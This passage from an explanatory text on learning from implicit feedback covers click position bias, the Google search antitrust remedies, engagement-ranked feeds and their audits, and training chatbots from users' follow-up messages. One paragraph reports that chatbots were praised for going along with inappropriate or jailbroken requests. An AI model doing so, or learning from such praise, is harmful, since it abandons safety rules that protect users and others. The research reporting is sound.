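The rates may also vary between searches, but the model has only one rate for each position. In the eye-tracking experiment, students looked at lower results more often when the order was reversed. People probably look further down when the top results are poor. A rate for rank 5 measured mostly on good result pages would then be too low for bad ones, and clicks at rank 5 on the bad pages would get too much weight.

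Trust bias is harder to fit into the model. Students looked at the first two results about equally often but strongly preferred to click the first, so correcting only for where people look would leave most of this preference in the data. Swapping results works better because it measures the whole effect of position on clicks, including trust. But a single weight for each position is enough only if trust increases clicks on good and bad results in the same proportion. If trust mainly increases clicks on bad results, the right weight depends on how good the result is, which is what we were trying to find out. Joachims and colleagues note that the model can be extended to let position also affect the chance that someone clicks a result after looking at it.

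Correcting for position bias doesn't fix other problems with clicks. A misleading snippet gets undeserved clicks at any rank, and some clicks come from automated programs. Search companies can also record whether someone stays on the page or comes straight back, but viewing time is an imperfect measure of quality too.

### Click data in *US v. Google*

Search companies have rarely explained how much they rely on clicks, but the US government's antitrust case against Google put sworn testimony about this on the public record. In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through contracts that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones. In September 2025 the court decided on remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which repeats its earlier finding that "at every stage of the search process,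 user data is a critical input". This data includes which links people click, how long they hover over a link, and how quickly they come back from a page.

According to the testimony, Google's Navboost system combines records of people's queries with their clicks on web results. One witness described it as a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". A larger version, Glue, also covers the other things on a results page, such as maps and images. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users around the world. Microsoft's Bing takes more than 17 years to receive that much data.

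A table of past clicks is most useful for queries that many people repeat. For unusual queries, Google needs a model that can generalise from other searches. One such model, RankEmbed, learns from a portion of 70 days of search logs and from relevance scores given by human raters. It uses a hundredth of the data that Google's earlier ranking models used, yet gives better results. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that a later version particularly helped with unusual queries.

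The court's description of these systems doesn't mention a correction for position bias. Google could make one, because Glue records which results were on the page as well as which ones people clicked, and Google can run experiments on the page.

Clicks seem to matter much less for Google's language models. Google considered using click and query data in the initial training of Gemini, its main family of models, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. It does use "Search data" in the later training of a model that helps write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was or how much difference it made.

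The US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors. Each competitor will get the data at least twice, up to a limit to be set later. Google can keep the models, the ranking signals they produce and the raters' scores. The court refused to make Google share the data used to train Gemini models, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google's advantage in search data made its AI products better than rival products.

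Google objected that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy, and the court agreed the concern was valid. If someone in a small town searches for a rare illness, the query could identify them even without a name attached. Experts for both sides thought Google could protect people by adding random noise or by withholding records that too few people have in common. But these measures make the data less useful. When Google shared search data under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries. Rivals said they most needed help with unusual queries, which such filters are most likely to remove.

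Competitors would also have difficulty learning from this data because they can't run swap experiments on Google's results pages. They would need another way to estimate how often Google's users look at each position. Without a correction, they would partly be learning Google's existing order. Google warned in court that rivals could use the data to train a language model to mimic its rankings. The court thought this concern was overstated and noted that the remedy was meant to help rivals improve their search engines.

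The order was still in dispute in late 2026. In December 2025 the court issued a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the details of the final judgment. In January 2026 Google announced in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that it was appealing and had asked for a pause in some of the remedies. MLex (2026) reported that Judge Amit Mehta refused the pause on 7 May because data sharing was still months away. Google can ask again, and the Department of Justice must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access to the data.

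The government also appealed, seeking to overturn the part of the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October, Google urged the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding itself (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google succeeds, the data-sharing order will lose its legal basis. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

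A similar dispute is under way in Europe. EU rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that can search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, July 2026). In September, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), Google challenged the order in an EU court, citing privacy risks, and asked the court to suspend it while the case is heard.

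## Viewing time and engagement as the thing to be maximised

Correcting clicks for position bias gives a better estimate of what people would choose to open, but it doesn't show whether they were glad they did. Services that offer videos, songs or posts can also record how long people stay, whether they reply and whether they come back the next day. Few people rate what they watch, so recommenders, the programs that choose these items, are trained mostly on these records. Designers have to decide which of these measures to train them to increase.

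### Learning taste without ratings

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television recommender that learned only from viewing records. These records don't clearly show dislike, because someone who never watched a show may never have heard of it. More viewing doesn't necessarily mean more liking either, since people may watch their favourite film once and a series they quite like every week, or fall asleep with the television on.

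The researchers dealt with this by splitting each record into a preference and a confidence. Let *r* be the number of times a person has watched a show, counting 70% of a show as 0.7. The preference is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is 1 + 40*r*, where 40 worked well in their experiments.

| Viewing record | *r* | Preference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
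| Watched 70% | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched twice | 2 | 1 | 81 |

Watching a show again therefore never raises the preference above 1. It only makes the system surer that the preference is real.

The model gives each person and each show a list of numbers, typically between 20 and 200 of them. To predict a preference, it multiplies the person's numbers by the show's corresponding numbers and adds up the results. Training looks for the lists that minimise

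the sum, over every pair of a person and a show, of confidence × (preference − prediction)²,

plus a penalty on large numbers, which discourages the model from fitting accidents in the data.

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a show that someone has never watched and 0.5 for one they have watched twice. The first error adds 0.25 to the sum and the second adds 81 × 0.25 = 20.25. Training therefore puts much more weight on predicting the watched show correctly and can leave a large error on the unwatched one. This makes recommendations possible, because a good recommendation is usually a show with a recorded preference of 0 and a high prediction.

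The sum can have billions of terms, but the calculation has a shortcut. If the shows' numbers stay fixed, a formula gives the best numbers for each person, and vice versa. The program alternates between calculating the people's numbers and the shows' numbers, usually about ten times.

The simple version of the rule treats some rejections as approval. If someone turns off a show after watching 5% of it, the rule records a preference of 1 with a confidence of 3. Hu and colleagues noted that designers could require a minimum amount of viewing before counting a preference.

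### How YouTube's model learned to predict seconds

In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention, the rate at which people keep coming back, rose in the long term. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered this and many other company disclosures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms.

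*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a later version of the system. One model picks candidate videos from YouTube's collection, and another ranks them by predicting how long a person will watch each one. The ranking model uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions such as whether someone will click.

Logistic regression estimates odds, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 6,000 seconds in total. The ordinary odds of a click are 20/980. YouTube's engineers changed how much each showing counts in training. According to an online summary with the same title as the paper, a showing that led to a click counts in proportion to the time watched, and any other showing counts once. If time is measured in seconds, the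 model is trained as if there had been 6,000 clicks and 980 showings without a click.

To see what odds this produces, let *A* be the total weight of the clicked showings, *B* the total weight of the rest, and *c* the model's estimated chance of a click. Training minimises

−*A* ln *c* − *B* ln(1 − *c*),

which is smallest when *A*/*c* = *B*/(1 − *c*). The odds, *c*/(1 − *c*), are then *A*/*B*. In our example they are 6,000/980, or about 6.1. The true average is 6,000/1,000, or 6.0 seconds per showing.

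The two numbers are close because few people clicked. The formula divides by the number of showings without a click instead of by all showings. If a fraction *f* of showings leads to a click, the learned odds are therefore the true average divided by 1 − *f*. At a click rate of 2%, the estimate is about 2% too high. At 20%, it is 25% too high, which can change the ranking. A video with a 20% click rate and a true average of 5.5 seconds would get odds of about 6.9 and rank above the video in our example, even though people watch it for less time per showing.

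Predicting viewing time helps against misleading titles, but it also favours length:

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Average viewing per click | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title, most people leave | 50 | 20 seconds | 1,000/950 ≈ 1.1 |
| Five-minute answer, watched in full | 20 | 300 seconds | 6,000/980 ≈ 6.1 |
| Two-minute answer, watched in full | 20 | 120 seconds | 2,400/980 ≈ 2.4 |

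A system that maximises clicks would put the misleading video first, while one that maximises viewing time would put it last. But the second system would also rank the five-minute answer far above the two-minute one, even if both answer the question equally well.

### What platforms have disclosed since

The claim that a platform maximises something is often unclear. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four possible meanings. A company may have an overall goal, such as the number of daily users. Its teams may have goals for the next 6 to 12 months, which they check against a group of users who did not get the new features. The company may decide whether to launch a change based on a test lasting a week or two. It also has a formula for ranking individual items. A platform can rank posts by predicted clicks and still reject a change to the formula that makes people visit less often.

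Platforms need a formula to rank posts because a goal like keeping people entertained doesn't determine which post to show next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The usual formula is a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chances that the user will click or reply, with adjustments.

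Twitter, now called X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that TikTok predicted viewing time, likes and comments.

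Other companies have said that they use surveys too. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, trains a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would answer, and uses the predictions in ranking. Facebook has described models that predict whether people would call a post worth their time, and Instagram asks whether a short video is entertaining or funny. Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop that produced the paper by Cunningham and colleagues used surveys about individual items. But these were large companies that had agreed to discuss the subject, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the use of surveys in recommendation is "far from pervasive". Where platforms use them, engagement usually still counts for much more than the survey responses.

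Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement mainly because it brings people back more often. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. A group of Twitter users who had been without the ranked feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These experiments compare chronological feeds with the full ranking systems, which also contain quality filters and other adjustments, so the differences may not be due to engagement predictions alone.

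### The argument from inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people can freely spend more time with a ranked feed without preferring it, so even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can misread what they want. They compare the platform to a host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

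The researchers' first premise is that platforms infer what people want from their behaviour. The second is that people sometimes act on impulse, against their own considered judgement. The researchers model this as two decision-makers in one person: system 1, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and system 2, which thinks ahead. The third premise is that system 1 is faster, so if an item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one before system 2 can stop. The fourth is that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Finally, the platform can observe how long a session lasts but not which system prolonged it, so it can't tell from the session alone whether a longer one means that the person is getting more of what they want or finding it harder to leave.

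The mathematical version divides a session into two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. Each item is worth *v* to the person on average and costs them *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but each one still costs *W*. System 1 keeps the session going with probability *p* each time, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. Adding the two phases gives

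expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Now suppose that *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, and that the platform starts with content that holds system 2's interest for five items and doesn't appeal to system 1 at all. The platform can lengthen sessions in different ways:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the person |
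|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the person will put up with | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

In both middle rows the session is twice as long as before, so an A/B test that measured session length would give both changes the same score, even though one doubled the person's benefit and the other halved it.

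The last row shows where a platform ends up if it can change only moreishness and keeps maximising session length. System 2 decides whether to visit, and the person stays away once a visit does more harm than good. The longest sessions people will accept therefore leave them with no net benefit. If the platform increases moreishness slightly further, the person quits and session length drops from 15 to zero. This would baffle the people running the platform, since engagement had risen steadily until then.

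Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 towards 1 also raises the value of each item from 3 towards 4, because funnier videos are both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. With *q* at 0.8, the person does best when *p* is about 0.55. They consume about 6.2 items and get a benefit of about 11.5, compared with 10 when *p* is zero. But the longest sessions, at about 19.7 items, again give zero benefit. Engagement is a good guide to benefit only in the early part of this range.

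Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, the choice that maximises engagement is close to the best one for users. They call such content salad, as opposed to junk food. A platform can't tell which it is serving from session lengths alone, but a small amount of survey data could help. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

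The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt it as a point of view and don't try to prove it. A tired person who watches silly videos for an hour may have needed the rest, and the regret afterwards may be the mistake. But engagement can rise without more benefit even when impulses play no part. Content can keep people longer because it takes longer to give them what they came for, as when someone has to sit through a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The five-minute answer in the YouTube example has this problem.

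The model's prediction about quitting depends on people correctly judging what an average visit is worth to them. If they overestimate it, they may keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off on average. The model also leaves out habit, because in it past sessions don't change how much a person wants the next one.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

What people engage with can differ from what they prefer on reflection, but only evidence from real platforms can show how much. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Milli and colleagues tested something similar on Twitter, without the company's help.

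The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online work platform in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets mixed together in random order and asked about every tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made the reader feel and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

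The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| What the researchers measured | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side, in political tweets | +0.24 |
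| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

On average, readers wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so the study doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they would reject. But they wanted the political tweets that the ranking picked less than the chronological political tweets, and the ranked ones were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. Those data cover all tweets, so they don't show whether the political tweets in particular kept people there.

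Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by people's stated wishes. From the roughly 20 tweets each person was shown, they kept the ten that the person most wanted. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. People mostly removed attacks on their own side. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce anger in the feed without exposing them to more opposing views.

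The audit has some limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The re-ranking could choose from only 20 tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. The chronological timeline isn't free of the algorithm's influence either, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. (Whether ranking changes users over time is a separate question, which comes later.)

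*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, points to a possible cause. It covered the feeds of 715 Americans in September and October 2024. Participants said how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, were to them, and a language model identified which of these each post expressed. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in their feed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30. The values that X's ranking made more prominent scored −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the score for Republicans was slightly positive.

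How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on the kind of engagement. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the scores were 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If X still used similar weights in 2024, an angry reply counted as strong evidence that the person wanted more of the same. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their engagement data come from only 149 people and 961 events. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the gap comes from the engineers' choice of weights, which they could change while still using behavioural data.

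### Do surveys and retention solve the problem?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers, because people may say what they think they should, and their answers may not predict what they do. If someone tells a researcher that they dislike angry political content but spends every evening reading it, their answer isn't obviously better evidence of what they want than their reading habits.

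Platforms have found many problems with surveys. People can give quite different answers when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. Participants in the 2023 workshop said it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. YouTube's options were at one time "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which let users distinguish between degrees of praise. Companies can also choose a question for the results it gives. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

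Surveys have one advantage over clicks. The platform can choose at random whom to ask and about which post, whereas engagement data come disproportionately from a small number of very active people. But few people answer surveys, so the platform has to predict everyone else's answers. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). That may be enough to improve an average over millions of posts, but it is a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post.

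Even so, in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several companies at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Long-term retention is the other common remedy, and there is better evidence that it reveals some mistakes that a few weeks of data would miss. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite and removed many of the quality measures from some people's ranking, especially those aimed at clickbait. After a month these people saw about 0.4% more posts,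 but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

However, people may keep returning to a platform without being satisfied with it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person comes back as long as a visit leaves them with any benefit. The person with moreish content in the table gets a benefit of 5 out of a possible 20 and keeps visiting. Retention would reveal a problem only when the benefit fell to zero.

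*Retentive Relevance* (2026), a study at Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, surveyed users of a video feed in 18 countries immediately after showing them a video. Some were asked whether it had been worth their time, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model that used only behaviour and background information to predict who would come back the next day was right 78% of the time. Adding the "worth your time" answers did not change its accuracy, while adding the answers about returning raised it to 83%.

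Bakhshi and colleagues take this as support for their new question, and it clearly predicts returns better. But the result also means that knowing whether people found a video worthwhile added almost nothing to Meta's ability to predict whether they would be back the next day. If so, a platform that optimises for next-day return has little reason to care whether people find its videos worthwhile. The new question doesn't measure that either, because it asks people what they expect to do, and someone who wishes they could stop using the app could honestly answer "very likely".

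The researchers then trained a model to predict answers to the new question and used it to adjust the ranking in a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. These results suggest that platforms can sometimes improve quality without reducing retention. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too short to show whether people were better off.

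Direct measures of satisfaction rarely change enough to guide decisions. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Most ranking experiments change broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The order of posts may matter little to most people's lives, but an average can also hide a large effect on a few people. These experiments also don't capture how ranking changes what everyone else writes and posts.

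## What people do in chatbot conversations as feedback

People talking to a chatbot often explain what was wrong with an answer, because that is the easiest way to get a better one. Developers can then learn from the specific complaint, whereas someone who scrolls past a post or turns off a video usually gives no reason. But it can be hard to tell whether a message is about the previous answer.

### What a conversation leaves behind

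A chat service can record what people write and also what they do with an answer. Nearly all of these signals have more than one plausible reading:

| What the user does | It may mean that | But it may also mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the question | The answer missed the point | The user has thought of a better question |
| Corrects the answer | The answer was wrong | The user is wrong, or has changed the requirements |
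| Says thanks | The answer solved the problem | The user is being polite before giving up |
| Presses the button for a new answer | The old answer was bad | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Copies the answer | The user plans to use it | The user wants to check it, or show someone the mistake |
| Edits the text or code | It needed fixing | It was good enough to be worth finishing |
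| Leaves | The user has what they came for | The user has given up |

The same user message can have different implications for training. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a report, gets four paragraphs, and replies, "Can you make it shorter?" If the summary was too long, the developer should train the model to write shorter ones for everyone. If the summary was fine and the user now needs another version for a text message, there is nothing to correct. If the user likes short answers to everything, the model should change for this user only.

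More messages from the same person can help. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) records the numbers a model computes internally when it first answers and when it answers again after the user's comment, then averages the difference over many conversations with that user. Changes specific to one task should mostly cancel out, while a lasting preference, such as for short answers, should remain. Adding this average to the model's internal numbers shifts its answers to new questions in the same direction, without any training.

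In a test with 40 simulated users, the best version raised the model's Elo score from 1364 to 1605, a gap that corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. However, language models played the users and judged the answers, so the result doesn't show that real people's comments are as consistent as the simulated users' comments.

### How often people give feedback, and who gives praise

Liu and colleagues count rephrasing and correction as implicit feedback, and they studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out models and compare their answers. WildChat comes from a chatbot that people could use for free in exchange for letting its operators keep the logs.

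The researchers read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and labelled every message after the first. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They also looked at 74 LMSYS conversations, which came from an earlier study of feedback and weren't a random sample. There, feedback appeared in 43 of the 74 second messages and in 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

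These shares are high partly because the definition is broad. Asking the chatbot to label an axis on a plot counts as negative feedback because the first plot lacked the label. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 had checked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations and satisfaction in 5%. We can't directly compare a share of conversations with a share of messages, but complaints outnumber praise in both counts.

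Researchers use language models to find the feedback because nobody can read a million conversations. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it did badly even with examples in its instructions. It found 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. By the researchers' counts, about 83% of all the follow-up messages were feedback, so flagging every message would have done better on both measures.

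Praise can also be misleading. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found people praising the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Training a model to repeat praised answers would therefore teach it to ignore those rules more often. Complaints had less to do with safety rules, as refusals made up under 3% of answers and were about as common among criticised answers as among others.

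### Why using the complaints helped only on short questions

Liu and colleagues first tried simply rewarding praised answers and penalising criticised ones. On WildBench, a test of long, complex requests from real users, this lowered the score of a small model, Vicuna-7B, from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved or stayed about the same.

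The researchers then tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers after seeing the complaints, and trained the small models to reproduce the new answers. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests without seeing the complaints, and answer a random selection of other requests. Each training set had 20,000 conversations. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by people. GPT-4 graded both tests.

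| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The researchers repeated this with both models and both collections. Of the three kinds of training data, the rewritten answers gave the best MT-Bench score in three of the four combinations and the worst WildBench score in all four.

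Liu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or the problem may be that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

Another result supports the second explanation. A reward model compared the rewritten answers with ones GPT-4o-mini wrote without the complaint. Given only the original LMSYS request, it scored the rewritten answer higher 19% of the time. Given the complaint too, it did so 48% of the time. The rewritten answers were responding to something the user hadn't yet asked for. If the small model is trained on the request and the rewritten answer without the complaint, it learns to answer a plain request for a summary with something short enough for a text message.

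### Learning from the next message by self-distillation

Liu and colleagues needed a stronger model to write the improved answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* doesn't need one, because it trains a model to imitate how that same model responds when also given the user's next message. Researchers call this self-distillation, since distillation means training one model to imitate another.

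A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The method takes an answer from the log and computes the probability of each of its tokens twice. The first time, the model sees only the conversation up to that answer. The second time, it also sees the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The training signal for each token is

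log-ratio = ln (probability with the next message / probability without it).

Training makes the token more likely if the log-ratio is positive and less likely if it is negative. This affects future responses, when the model has no such message to guide it.

In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

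| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model's mistake was adding a comma instead of stopping. After the comma, the rest of the sentence follows naturally whether or not the model's input includes the complaint, so training mostly discourages the comma and slightly encourages "YES". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct part.

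We can also see the method as closing a gap between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that after "YES" the model can only write a comma or stop. Without the complaint it does these with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, and with the complaint 0.05 and 0.95. The gap is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.05) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.95) ≈ 1.50,

which is the average log-ratio over the model's own choices, with the sign reversed. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It reaches zero when the model stops after "YES" 95% of the time without anyone telling it to.

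The instruction to use the message as a guide is important. If the model only inferred which answer had probably come before this complaint, long answers would become more likely, because they provoke it.

The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 examples from 14,000 WildChat conversations, using a subset that others had selected for containing feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on randomly chosen WildChat conversations:

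| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at interpreting the messages. Training the same model to copy the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Those answers came from GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

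Self-distillation deals well with some irrelevant messages. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the log-ratios were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing. But the method doesn't determine how widely a relevant comment applies. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative log-ratios. Training on those ratios makes the model write more formal work emails for everyone because one person wanted one.

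This is an advantage if each user has their own copy of the model. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers over 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

### Complaints as bad examples

DRIFT uses complaints mainly to identify bad answers. For each criticised answer in the log, the current model writes a new one. Wang and colleagues then train the model to prefer the new answer to the criticised one, and repeat the process with freshly written answers in the next round. The training increases

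margin = *β* × (ln [*P*(new) / *P*₀(new)] − ln [*P*(criticised) / *P*₀(criticised)]),

where *P* is an answer's probability under the model in training, *P*₀ is its probability under a fixed reference model, and *β* is a constant. The quantity to minimise is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). This is 0.69 when the margin is 0 and only 0.05 when the margin is 3, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well. In some other methods, the model writes both answers, which can become so similar that there is little left to learn from comparing them. DRIFT avoids this by keeping the criticised answer fixed.

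After two rounds of DRIFT's main training with about 11,000 criticised answers, Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench rose from 48.66 to 51.69, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.69% to 46.64%. But AlpacaEval's AI judge tends to favour long answers, and the length-corrected win rate rose only from 39.73% to 42.72%. Most of this smaller gain came before the main training. A preliminary step, using 491 conversations in which a user first complained and then approved of a revised answer, had already raised the corrected win rate to 42.06%.

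Wang and colleagues also tested SPIN, which does roughly the reverse by treating the logged answers that satisfied users as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. After two rounds, the WildBench score had fallen to 37.86. As in the copying experiment on Qwen3-4B, imitating older chatbots' answers made a newer model worse, even though users had liked the answers this time.

DRIFT's gains depend on the new answers usually being better than the criticised ones. The mathematical argument for the method assumes this, but the procedure doesn't check it. The assumption is plausible when a newer model replaces disliked answers from older models. But if the model doesn't know the subject, its new answer may be as wrong as the old one.

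It is also unclear how much the users' complaints contribute. DRIFT worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. The WildBench gain was 3.03 points when real complaints determined the rejected answers and 2.25 when GPT-4's scores did. Researchers could measure what the complaints add by training with rejected answers picked at random from the same older chatbots.

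### Deciding how widely a comment applies

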